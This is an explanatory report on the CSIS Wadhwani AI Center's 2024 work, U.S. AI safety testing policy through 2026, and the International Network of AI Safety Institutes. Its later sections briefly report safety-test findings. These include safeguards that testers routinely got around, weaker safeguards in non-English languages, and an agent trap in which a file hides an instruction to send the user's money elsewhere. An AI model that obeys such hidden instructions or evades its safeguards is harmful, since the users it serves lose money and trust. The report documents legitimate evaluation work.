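# What the CSIS Wadhwani AI Center Published in 2024

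## The Center, its 2024 publications and the terms they use

The Wadhwani AI Center (the Center) is the artificial intelligence programme of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, D.C. CSIS is a bipartisan, nonprofit research organisation, founded in 1962, that works mainly on foreign policy and national security. It launched the programme on 3 April 2023 with a $5 million commitment from one of its trustees, Romesh Wadhwani, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had founded and led software and AI companies (CSIS, 2023). The programme was first called the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, and the shorter name came into use during 2024. The Center's staff write research and policy recommendations, testify to Congress and brief officials privately.

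Gregory C. Allen, the founding director, led the Center throughout 2024. He had joined CSIS in 2022 from the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he was director of strategy and policy. According to the biography in USCC's *Gregory C. Allen* (2023), from the congressional commission on U.S.-China economic and security relations, he oversaw the department's AI strategy there and pushed through reforms to speed up its adoption of AI. His background shows in the Center's 2024 work, most of which assumes that the United States should lead China in AI and examines how well a given policy serves that goal. The Wire China introduced Allen to its readers as one of the most influential analysts in Washington on chip exports.

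Allen's views are not an official CSIS position. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a separate CSIS paper, argues that broad, unilateral American controls have "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American chipmaking tools. Allen comes close to concluding the opposite in his study of the same industry.

### What the Center published in 2024

The year's first publication, *2024 AI Policy Forecast* (Allen and Adamson, 2024), came out on 30 January. It looked back over 2023 and set an agenda for the year ahead. (Georgia Adamson was then a research assistant at the Center.) Much of the document is a record, with a dated timeline, takeaways and a glossary. Allen and Adamson judged that the risk of AI causing human extinction had become a mainstream concern for governments during 2023. They called the success of export controls in slowing China "mixed", because the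 Chinese company Huawei had released a phone with an advanced chip despite them. They also relayed a worry that the companies building AI had a conflict of interest in helping to shape the rules for it.

The agenda consists of ten questions, which the Center promised to take up in its research during the year:

1. Will international talks on AI governance produce tangible results?
2. How will third-party red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, work in practice?
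3. Can Congress pass comprehensive AI legislation?
4. What will Italy, as president of the G7, add to the Hiroshima AI Process, the group's 2023 effort to agree on guidelines for AI developers?
5. Will making models bigger keep producing new capabilities?
6. Will the Defense Department find enough money for Replicator, its plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems?
7. How will American and allied export controls affect China's progress in AI and semiconductors?
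8. What will AI do to the year's elections?
9. Will open-source models stay near the leading edge?
10. Will the technology giants go on dominating AI development?

Despite its title, the list is more useful as a guide to what the Center planned to work on than as a forecast. Allen and Adamson gave no probabilities or expected answers, so nobody can score it against what happened. The Center's main publications over the following months did concentrate on three of the listed subjects: governance talks, the testing of models, and export controls.

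On 31 July Allen interviewed Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body that researches and tests advanced AI. *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* is the transcript of that interview. Two publications followed in October. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by Allen and research associate Isaac Goldston, is a question-and-answer guide to a presidential directive issued on 24 October. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, by Allen and Adamson, makes recommendations for a new group of AI safety institutes from several countries, which was about to hold its first meeting.

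Allen wrote the last two papers alone. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published in November, is about the companies that make chipmaking machines. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, published in December, is about the rules that the Commerce Department issued on 2 December. Allen analysed more than 200 pages of regulation for it within the month. The paper cites a government notice of 9 December, so it cannot have appeared before then.

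Allen started CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* in January 2024 with H. Andrew Schwartz as co-host, and released an episode about every two weeks. In March the Center published a report on the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and an accompanying episode on that month's meetings of G7 ministers. Military AI came up often: the Israeli army's reported use of an AI system in April, Replicator in May, autonomous weapons in Ukraine in July, and an interview the same month with Radha Plumb, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer. CSIS's day-long conference on 9 December, *International AI Policy* (2024), was about what the G7 and similar bodies would do next.

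### How the reports are made, and what a reader can check

Most of the Center's evidence comes from official texts. Allen and his co-authors read a regulation or memorandum closely, quote the passages that matter and explain what they require. Anyone can look up the originals, so this part of the work is the easiest to trust or correct. The same is true of on-the-record interviews, such as Kelly's, or Allen's conversation with the White House AI adviser Ben Buchanan at CSIS's December conference. But a transcript proves only that an official made a statement, and serving officials seldom criticise their own policy.

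The publications contain some slips. For example, a callout in the *2024 AI Policy Forecast* gives 450 per cent as the rise in mentions of AI on company earnings calls, but the body text gives 77 per cent for those calls and 450 per cent for the growth of private investment in generative AI.

Allen explains how he got the numbers used in the November study. For example, he estimates how much equipment American companies sell to China from factories outside the United States. He took the China revenue that the three largest American equipment makers report, subtracted services and any business unrelated to chips, and compared the remainder with official data on semiconductor machinery exports from the United States to China. If sales exceed exports, the companies must be shipping the difference from other countries. The match is imperfect because the trade data also count foreign-owned firms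 that export from the United States, though Allen notes that the three companies dominate the category. Readers could repeat the calculation using public sources.

Data on the Chinese side are thinner. For research spending, Allen used the accounts of the eight largest publicly traded Chinese equipment firms. That leaves out Shanghai Microelectronics Equipment and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which publish no such figures, and the Huawei subsidiaries may spend a lot. One firm in the sample, Naura, also makes equipment for batteries and solar panels and does not report its research spending on those separately. Allen acknowledges these limits and claims only that the overall trend is probably right, which seems fair.

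Nobody outside CSIS can check its unnamed sources. Eleven claims in its December report and five in its November study rest on what government officials or people in industry "told CSIS". Some are minor, or later events could confirm them, such as the assurance from officials that they meant to leave an older type of memory chip on sale to China. Others are more important. Industry sources said that Chinese chipmakers kept buying American machines through networks of shell companies, and government sources said that the Commerce Department listens to exporters more than other agencies do. Allen does not identify which agency the government sources worked for, and an official at a rival department would have a motive to say this.

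Anonymous sourcing is common in Washington, and people who describe evasion of export controls would often not talk if they were named. Their claims are best read as what well-placed people believed in 2024. They are weaker evidence than a company's accounts, and readers have to rely on Allen's judgement about whom to believe.

The Center discloses its funding report by report. The *2024 AI Policy Forecast* thanks the Wadhwani Foundation, Wadhwani's charity. The RAND Corporation, another research organisation, supported the November study. Allen states that general support to CSIS funded the December report and that it had no direct sponsor. This rules out a chipmaker paying for that report specifically, but leaves open who the general donors were.

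Microsoft paid for the October report on the network of safety institutes and had an interest in its subject. Allen and Adamson note in CSIS's Network report that Microsoft belonged to the U.S. institute's consortium of outside partners and had just signed a letter urging Congress to put the institute on a legal footing. The report is favourable to such institutes. Allen and Adamson may well have held that view anyway, and nothing in the report suggests that Microsoft shaped the text. But the funding disclosure is a single line that doesn't include the amount or whether the company saw a draft.

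### Frontier models, chips and export controls

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model near the best performance available at the time. This follows the definition in the October 2024 presidential memorandum, which relies on public benchmarks and similar assessments. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were the standard examples. Frontier models handle a wide range of tasks, whereas earlier systems tended to do one, such as recognising faces. The definition is relative, so a model no longer meets it once better ones appear. Governments did not agree on a definition, and Allen and Adamson complained in October 2024 that the word "frontier" had no common meaning. The European Union's AI Act instead sets a threshold based on computing power, at 10^25 calculations.

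Training and running such models takes specialised chips that must receive data quickly. *High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) is a stack of memory chips packaged with the processor, and it delivers far more data per second than ordinary memory. Without it, the processor sits idle waiting for data. Allen gives the example of a data centre full of chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each and do nothing 90 per cent of the time. By 2024 every advanced AI chip used HBM. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it made up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominated the supply.

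*Chipmaking equipment* means the machines inside a chip factory. Lithography tools print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, other machines deposit thin layers of material or etch them away, and measuring instruments check the result. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. In 2024, 28 nm was old technology, and 7 nm was about the most advanced process China could use to make chips in any quantity. Some machines are useful only for advanced chips, but many can make both old and advanced ones, which causes much of the difficulty with export controls.

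The United States controls exports mainly by requiring a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. If the bureau announces a "presumption of denial", the requirement amounts to a ban. What triggers it varies:

- Under a *country-wide control*, the destination is enough. A seller needs a licence for any buyer in China, whatever the buyer does.
- Under an *end-use control*, the requirement depends on what the buyer will do with the item, for instance whether a factory will use a machine to make advanced chips.
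- The *Entity List* works by name. It is the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports need a licence.

Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, treat controls on services as a further type.

Suppose a Chinese factory orders an etching machine that can process both 28 nm and 7 nm wafers. A country-wide control would stop the sale, along with a good deal of harmless trade. An end-use control would allow it if the factory makes only older chips. The seller has to find out whether that is true, but the buyer can lie, and the seller breaks the rule only by exporting *knowingly*. The Entity List removes the need for that enquiry, but a listed company can get around it by setting up a new company under another name. In a 2023 foreword reposted by The Republic of Agora (2023), Allen called the American controls of October 2022 a turning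 point, partly because many of them applied to China as a whole, whereas earlier controls had depended on the use or the user.

The *foreign direct product rule* applies U.S. export controls to goods made abroad with U.S. technology or equipment, so that foreign companies can't simply supply the goods that American companies are barred from selling. Allen describes two older forms of it. One covers foreign goods with American content. If a country buys an American rocket engine, builds it into a missile and sells the missile, American controls can still apply. They usually apply when American content exceeds 25 per cent of the product's value, though for some goods any amount counts. The other form covers goods made with American machines. In 2020 the first Trump administration restricted the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed. The chips were Taiwanese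 products, but TSMC relied heavily on American equipment to make them. Foreign governments often object that the rule extends American law into their territory.

### A change of director

Allen no longer runs the Center. CSIS (2025) named Aalok Mehta as director on 4 November 2025. Mehta came from Google, where he led policy on responsible AI. He had earlier overseen domestic policy at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT, and had also worked on technology policy at the White House. In his Senate testimony, Allen (2025) still drew on the November and December 2024 reports. On 16 April 2026, in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, Allen announced that he was leaving CSIS and introduced Mehta as the new host. CSIS now lists Adamson and Goldston as former research associates, so all three people who wrote the main 2024 reports have left the Center.

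## The Biden executive order, the security memorandum and the U.S. AI Safety Institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of its 110 pages instruct federal agencies to act, often within a year, on subjects from biological weapons to housing discrimination. Cameron Kerry, writing for Brookings (2024), thought its most consequential result was perhaps the White House budget office's March 2024 guidance, which required agencies to assess the risks before using AI in decisions affecting people's rights or safety.

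The main requirement for AI companies was that developers of very large models tell the Commerce Department that the models existed and report the results of their safety tests, which the government would keep confidential. The threshold was 10^26 calculations in training, about ten times what most models on the market in mid-2024 had used.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute grew out of the same effort. Vice President Harris announced it at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, and the Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency. Kelly, its director, had helped shape the order at the White House. In her July 2024 interview with CSIS, she said that NIST's long record of basic research suited an institute that would do research, test models and write guidance, with each activity informing the others. The institute had no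 power to regulate, so it relied on companies' promises to cooperate, a consortium of 280 outside organisations, and specialists such as Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback.

### Two ways of judging implementation

On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due that year on schedule, "more than one hundred in all". For Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, researchers at Stanford University divided the order into 150 requirements and looked for public evidence that agencies had met each one. They could confirm 11 of the 21 that the White House claimed at 90 days, and 49 of the 69 it claimed at 180 days. Agencies may well have met the rest without publishing proof, but outsiders could not verify that.

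Courtney Radsch wrote in the Brookings collection that, according to the administration, agencies had completed all 150 requirements. The White House had claimed only that they had completed those due in the first year.

Even a confirmed action may achieve little. Sorelle Friedler, another Brookings contributor, gave the example of an earlier order that required agencies to list their uses of AI. The Justice Department listed four in 2023 and did not include facial recognition, although government auditors had found that the department used it extensively.

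The Center's close readings and interviews are better suited to finding out what an instruction can accomplish than whether agencies followed it. For instance, Allen and Goldston noticed that Biden's security memorandum directed agencies to "coordinate" efforts to speed up permits for data centres and power lines. They took the word as an admission that much of the authority lay with Congress and with state and local governments. But the Center kept no tally of whether agencies did as they were told, and its readings and interviews offer little evidence of it. When Kelly told Allen that no agency had missed a deadline under the executive order, Allen didn't ask how anyone could check.

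### What the security memorandum asked for

The executive order had called for a separate document on national security, and Biden issued it on 24 October 2024. The National Security Memorandum on AI (the security memorandum) is nearly 40 pages long, plus a classified portion. In CSIS's explainer, Allen and Goldston call the memorandum by far the most comprehensive statement yet of American national security policy on AI. They stress that it deals almost entirely with frontier models, whereas the executive order also covered older technology.

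Allen and Goldston find three objectives in the memorandum. One is to keep the United States ahead in developing advanced AI by attracting skilled immigrants, building data centres and power plants, and protecting AI companies from spies. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke of adding "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power. Allen and Goldston compare this with total American generating capacity of 1,250 gigawatts and conclude that AI might come to use a quarter of the country's electricity. This estimate is rough because it equates capacity with consumption.

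Another objective is to get national security agencies to use frontier models sooner, which meant changing how they hire and buy technology. Allen and Goldston approve, but they note that the obstacles to hiring and buying were already well known and that agencies had struggled to remove them. The remaining objective is governance, which in the memorandum mostly concerns who may decide on a use of AI and by what process. Nearly every national security agency had to appoint a chief AI officer.

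Allen and Goldston also argue that the memorandum gave allies a fuller reason for the chip export controls of October 2022. The official justification at the time was that China's military would use advanced chips, especially in work on weapons of mass destruction. Some allies thought this too narrow a reason to reverse 25 years of trade policy. The memorandum made public the larger reason, which was that Washington regarded leadership in frontier AI as vital and would take extraordinary measures to keep it.

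This seems right about American motives, but it is less clear that the new reason helped to persuade anyone. The explainer cites no allied government that found it convincing. A government willing to give up sales to keep chips out of weapons programmes might be less willing to do so to preserve an American lead.

For the institute, the memorandum served as what one senior official called a "formal charter". Biden gave it four main tasks:

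- act as the government's primary point of contact for AI companies on testing
- within 180 days, seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, looking for threats to national security
- within 180 days, issue guidance for developers on testing models and managing their risks
- work with the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, on rapid classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks

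The testing target was modest. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed testing agreements in August 2024, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* recounts, and the White House said on 30 October that tests had begun. The memorandum added a presidential instruction to continue the work.

### The companion framework and its waiver

The White House published a second document on the same day, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. It covers all AI, including older systems, and bans some uses, such as removing humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, it sets minimum safeguards, which agencies had 180 days to put in place.

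A chief AI officer could waive those safeguards if they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" or do exceptionally grave damage to national security, among other grounds. Officers had to sign waivers personally and review them every year. They also had to report each waiver to agency leaders immediately, and to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. Allen and Goldston saw the waiver as a large increase in the power of chief AI officers. All the checks they list are inside the executive branch, so the public might never learn how often agencies used waivers.

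Mark MacCarthy of Brookings called the memorandum a missed opportunity because it mentioned lethal autonomous weapons only indirectly, when the United States could have taken the lead on a treaty about them. The framework left those weapons to an existing Pentagon directive.

Allen and Goldston warned that much of this depended on the election, since a new president would be in office when many of the deadlines arrived, including the 180-day deadlines in April 2025. They expected Kamala Harris to continue Biden's policy and thought Donald Trump might depart from it sharply. His party's platform promised to repeal the executive order, but he also wanted far more electricity for AI, so they thought he might cancel only parts of the memorandum.

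### The argument that safety speeds adoption

Allen asked Kelly what she would say to people who thought that being safe meant slowing down. She replied, "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation."

The argument's first step is that safer AI earns more trust. Allen gave the example of an electric car with a 10 per cent chance of bursting into flames, which few people would buy. That reasoning applies to dangers to the customer, but the institute's draft guidance of July 2024 was about deliberate misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, where the victims would mostly be other people. A bank choosing an AI model cares whether its answers are accurate, but gains little commercially if the model also refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. Kelly gave a better reason for working on those risks, which is that protecting national security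 and public safety is a core function of government, whether or not safety increases sales.

The next step, from trust to adoption, assumes that distrust is holding customers back. Radsch put the AI market's revenue at more than $214 billion in the year after the executive order, while companies were rushing products out, so many customers evidently weren't waiting for government tests. More cautious buyers may have been waiting, but neither Kelly nor Allen gave any figures.

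The last step, from adoption to innovation, is easier to accept because sales pay for research. Kelly also pointed out that a serious accident could be one of the biggest obstacles to innovation. This reason for doing safety work is closer to the case for buying insurance, and it doesn't depend on customers noticing the work.

Sullivan applied the same idea to national security agencies. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said, so officials who lack confidence in a system will be slow to try it. Allen and Goldston added that government staff worry about breaking rules they have never heard of, and that a clear list of banned uses and approval procedures would reassure them. This is the most convincing version of the argument, because the government writes the rules and employs the people who hesitate. Even so, the waiver shows that Biden's officials expected safeguards would sometimes get in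 the way.

In CSIS's Network report, Allen and Adamson compare AI safety to the brakes on a car. Brakes slow a car down, but nobody would dare drive fast without them. The comparison fits tools for stopping or correcting an AI system better than it fits the institute, which mainly set out to measure what models could do. An AI company may also escape much of the harm its model causes, unlike a driver, who is likely to be hurt in a crash.

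Their other comparison is with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars. Most American manufacturers take part willingly and advertise good ratings. Allen and Adamson suggest AI companies could likewise tell customers that a model had passed an institute's tests.

But a crash test measures something everyone agrees on, which is how well a car protects the people inside it. Allen and Adamson acknowledge in the same paper that neither "secure" nor "frontier" had an agreed meaning, and that there was no consensus on the steps for testing a model. Until testers agree on these things, the same model could get five stars in one country and three in another. Allen and Adamson could fairly reply that car ratings also took decades to develop, and that the institutes were meant to develop the methods. The comparison therefore supports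 funding research into measurement, but it gives little reason to expect that tests would win over customers soon. Car ratings also help buyers only because the government publishes them.

### Federal testing since January 2025

Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. In June 2025 his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). People expected the center to turn from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but it kept testing models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

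In May 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, was still doing most of what Biden had asked of it. It had renegotiated its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 5 May it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provided versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models were capable of. The agreements allowed classified testing, and CAISI remained the industry's primary point of contact.

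That changed on 2 June, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. NIST has only a consulting role. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

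Three days later Trump replaced the security memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds it along with "associated guidance", which presumably includes the companion framework and its waiver. The new memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure no supplier can switch off a system they rely on. The NSA and other security agencies are to write the testing methods.

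In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" and notes that both presidents made commanders accountable for how they use AI. In a separate assessment in the same piece, Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, points out that testing moved from a civilian standards body to the security agencies themselves. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memo gives agencies little guidance on protecting people's rights. These views are compatible, because the broad aims stayed much the same but Trump left the detailed rules for agencies to write later.

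Officials also told CAISI that month to stop publishing its reviews of models while they carried out the new order, according to unnamed sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The scheme was voluntary, but on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

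The administration finished designing its cyber tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Rozen (2026) could not get details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch its mistakes.

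CAISI lost its independence from the White House. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By October the center had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny body that had no permanent leader, reported to the White House and had stopped publishing its research.

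## The International Network of AI Safety Institutes

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the founding document but took part only through the EU. Kenya, which had not signed it, became a member in September.

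The UK government published that document, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which is about a page long. It lists steps that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and designing tests together. It sets no targets or deadlines, and it doesn't specify who would lead the Network, how members would vote or which other countries could join. Allen and Adamson wrote CSIS's Network report in October 2024 to suggest answers before the members' first meeting, in San Francisco.

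They gave the dates of that meeting as 21 and 22 November, a day late. NIST announced in a fact sheet on 20 November that the two-day event was opening that day, and TIME reported Raimondo's speech there the same day. The Network's *Mission statement* (2024) is dated 21 November, so the members issued it on the second day.

### Three reasons for a network

One reason Allen and Adamson give is that governments had no shared definitions or procedures for testing AI. In its code of conduct, for example, the G7 asks developers for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems without defining either word. If every country measured robustness on the same scale, each could still require a different score, as countries do with cars and aircraft, but trade would be easier because companies would not have to prove a product safe in a different way for each country.

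The argument assumes regulators would adopt whatever the institutes agreed on. Only the EU's member had a regulatory role, so elsewhere the institutes would have to persuade other officials. It also assumes the disagreement is mostly technical. Scientists may agree on how to measure the help a model gives a hacker, but a government that worries more about discrimination may want to measure something else.

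Another reason is economies of scale. The institutes had so far worked together in pairs, and Allen and Adamson thought ten of them could divide up the research and stop repeating one another's work. This only helps if each institute can rely on the others' results and coordination takes less work than it saves.

Repeating a test can be useful, though, because differing results can reveal errors that a team working alone would have had no reason to look for. In the Network's first joint test, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave the same maths problems to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that Singapore first measured a score of 89.9 per cent and the United States 96.4. The teams compared their code and traced the gap to how they extracted the model's answers and how much text they let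 it write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

The last reason Allen and Adamson give is that the Network's practices would mostly affect American companies, so the United States should help shape them. Under the EU's AI Act, the EU AI Office had to produce codes of practice by 2 May 2025 for developers of the largest models, almost all of them American. Allen and Adamson thought the office might draw on the Network's work if that work was mature enough. Even if it didn't, American officials would have direct contact with the people writing the codes.

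Borrowing was unlikely because the Network finished its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, fourteen months after the EU's deadline. The aim is also in tension with the search for shared definitions, because other members have less reason to trust a common standard if its main sponsor treats it as a way to advance its own interests.

### What the members had in common

Allen and Adamson surveyed the network's members using public statements and private conversations with officials. They put annual budgets at around $10 million and the staff of the more established institutes at 20 to 30, most of them technical experts. But unnamed sources told CSIS that the UK's institute had about £50 million ($65 million) a year, and the Biden administration had asked Congress for an extra $47.7 million for the U.S. institute and related work on AI standards. Canada had promised C$50 million over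 an unstated period, and the EU AI Office's safety unit was likely to have about 50 staff. Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would set up an institute. Allen and Adamson call the established institutes strongly similar in funding, but the UK institute's reported budget is more than six times the typical figure.

The survey sorts the institutes' work into nine possible functions. Most members planned to perform seven of them: research safety tools, build evaluation tools, test AI systems, publish standards, spread their findings to the public, form consortia of outside experts, and promote safety guidelines abroad. The other two are encouraging innovation at home and investigating breaches of domestic rules, and only the EU acted as a regulator.

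Allen and Adamson conclude that this overlap is "a strong basis for collaboration". But a stated function is only an intention, and two institutes that both plan to test AI systems may differ greatly in their computing power and skills. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked instead at what each member did in the Network's three published joint tests:

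| Member | Tests it helped to lead | Tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| United States, Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| EU, France, South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| Canada, Kenya | 0 | 0 |

For the third test, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran them on its own platform, and the scoring followed Singapore's rules. Wealth doesn't fully explain who ran the models, because Canada's role was much like Kenya's. The published accounts don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to do more, and they may describe the leaders' work in more detail than everyone else's. Even so, the stated functions did not reliably predict who would do what.

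### The nine recommendations

Allen and Adamson put nine questions to the members, three of them about goals, and answered each one. They advised the Network to complete a few specific projects before attempting more, because its members had little capacity and the law might stop them from sharing sensitive information about models. They also recommended that the Network publish a statement of its aims, research agenda and working methods, and treat the November meeting and the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as its first deadlines. In the medium term, they wrote, members should agree on how to test models, or at least on what terms such as "red teaming" mean.

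Allen and Adamson name few things that the Network should leave out. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, published a more specific paper for the same meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024). Adan, Guest and Araujo argue that the Network should not decide how much risk is acceptable, since that is a question of values. They also advise against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models, because companies would be less willing to share them and the information could help rivals copy dangerous capabilities.

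On the four questions about mechanisms, Allen and Adamson suggested that the institutes meet about every six months and start with research exchanges, which are cheap. They thought it too early to assign fixed specialities, but expected the American, British and Singaporean institutes to take on more than newcomers such as Kenya and Australia.

Allen and Adamson's most contestable proposal is that members' influence should be proportional to the time, money, expertise and resources they contribute. The United States and the UK would probably lead, although Allen and Adamson insist that the United States should contribute enough to deserve it. The rule rewards effort and avoids the paralysis that requiring everyone's consent can cause. But it would tend to give rich countries control of the agenda, because they can contribute most. It could also undervalue knowledge that costs little but that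 nobody else has. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues note that in the Network's third test, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. People who know those languages are best placed to catch such mistakes.

Adan, Guest and Araujo also favoured the strongest institutes. They proposed a small secretariat with permanent places, probably for the UK and the United States, and one to three rotating places for others. But they also proposed joint funding, which could pay for poorer members to take part and so meet some of the objection.

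Allen and Adamson also recommended relying on the AI summits for as long as the series lasted. They acknowledged that the summits were moving away from safety, which was to be one of only five topics in Paris, but saw this as a chance to present safety as a help to adoption. Summits can publicise that message, though they seem less suited to helping engineers work out why their test scores differ.

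The last two questions are about international strategy. Allen and Adamson wanted the Network to supply technical detail to bodies such as the G7, whose diplomats often lacked it. They would open membership to more countries, but might first require each to show a minimum level of expertise and capacity. Other countries could cooperate through partnerships with organisations such as the OECD.

This competence test would keep members who can't contribute out of a small technical group. But it would hold newcomers to a standard nobody had applied to the founders, two of which had not yet committed to having an institute. Adan, Guest and Araujo preferred tiers. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes, countries with newer efforts would be associates, and companies and universities could observe particular projects. The tiers gave them a way to involve China, either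 as an associate or through individual Chinese research bodies. Allen and Adamson don't discuss China's membership. The subject was delicate in San Francisco, where Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer warned in recorded remarks against letting the Chinese Communist Party "write the rules of the road".

New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) called for much wider participation. The think tank argued that technical experts could not achieve real cooperation by themselves while governments and companies treated AI as a race, and it wanted parallel talks that included civil society, universities, business and the Global South. Its loose model was the Pugwash conferences on nuclear risk, which began in 1957 with 22 scientists from ten countries. Pugwash is an odd example of broad participation, since it started as a small group of experts much like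 the Network, but it better supports the case for including rivals because Soviet scientists attended.

### From San Francisco to Seoul

In San Francisco, the members agreed on a mission statement and an American chair. Their four priorities were broad: safety research, best practices for testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and inclusion and information sharing. The meeting concentrated on AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment, a focus closer to the short list that Allen and Adamson had advised, though the members may well have arrived at it without CSIS's help.

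The most concrete result was a research agenda on AI-generated content, with more than $11 million in pledges from governments and charities. The figures in NIST's fact sheet add up to about that sum if only one year of South Korea's four-year, $7.2 million programme is counted. The largest pledge for the year, $3.8 million from the U.S. aid agency, was for safe and responsible AI in partner countries, which includes more than work on AI-generated content. On risk assessment, the members agreed only on six desirable qualities, such as "transparent" and "reproducible".

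In the same week, the American and British institutes released findings from their joint pre-release test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that people could "routinely" get around its safeguards. That test took place outside the Network, whose first two joint tests used models that anyone could download.

Members published the second test on 10 February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to evaluate two models in ten languages. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, with results within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. The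 exact figures are not very reliable because the reported results come from one run per language and most languages had few human reviewers.

The third test, in July 2025, was of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In one trap, described by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the agent gets a harmless request to read a file that contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks. The AI models used to mark the fraud and leak results disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model. An institute that relied on automated marking alone could therefore badly misjudge an agent's safety. The United States did not take part in this test,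 although the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among those at the Network's meeting in Vancouver that month. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no fourth joint test by October 2026.

The Vancouver meeting took place alongside a machine-learning conference, as did later ones in San Diego in December 2025 and Seoul in July 2026. The members therefore met about as often as Allen and Adamson had suggested, but did much of their work away from the summits, though the summits still served as deadlines. Before the Delhi summit in February 2026, where they planned to meet again, members published a list of points they agreed on.

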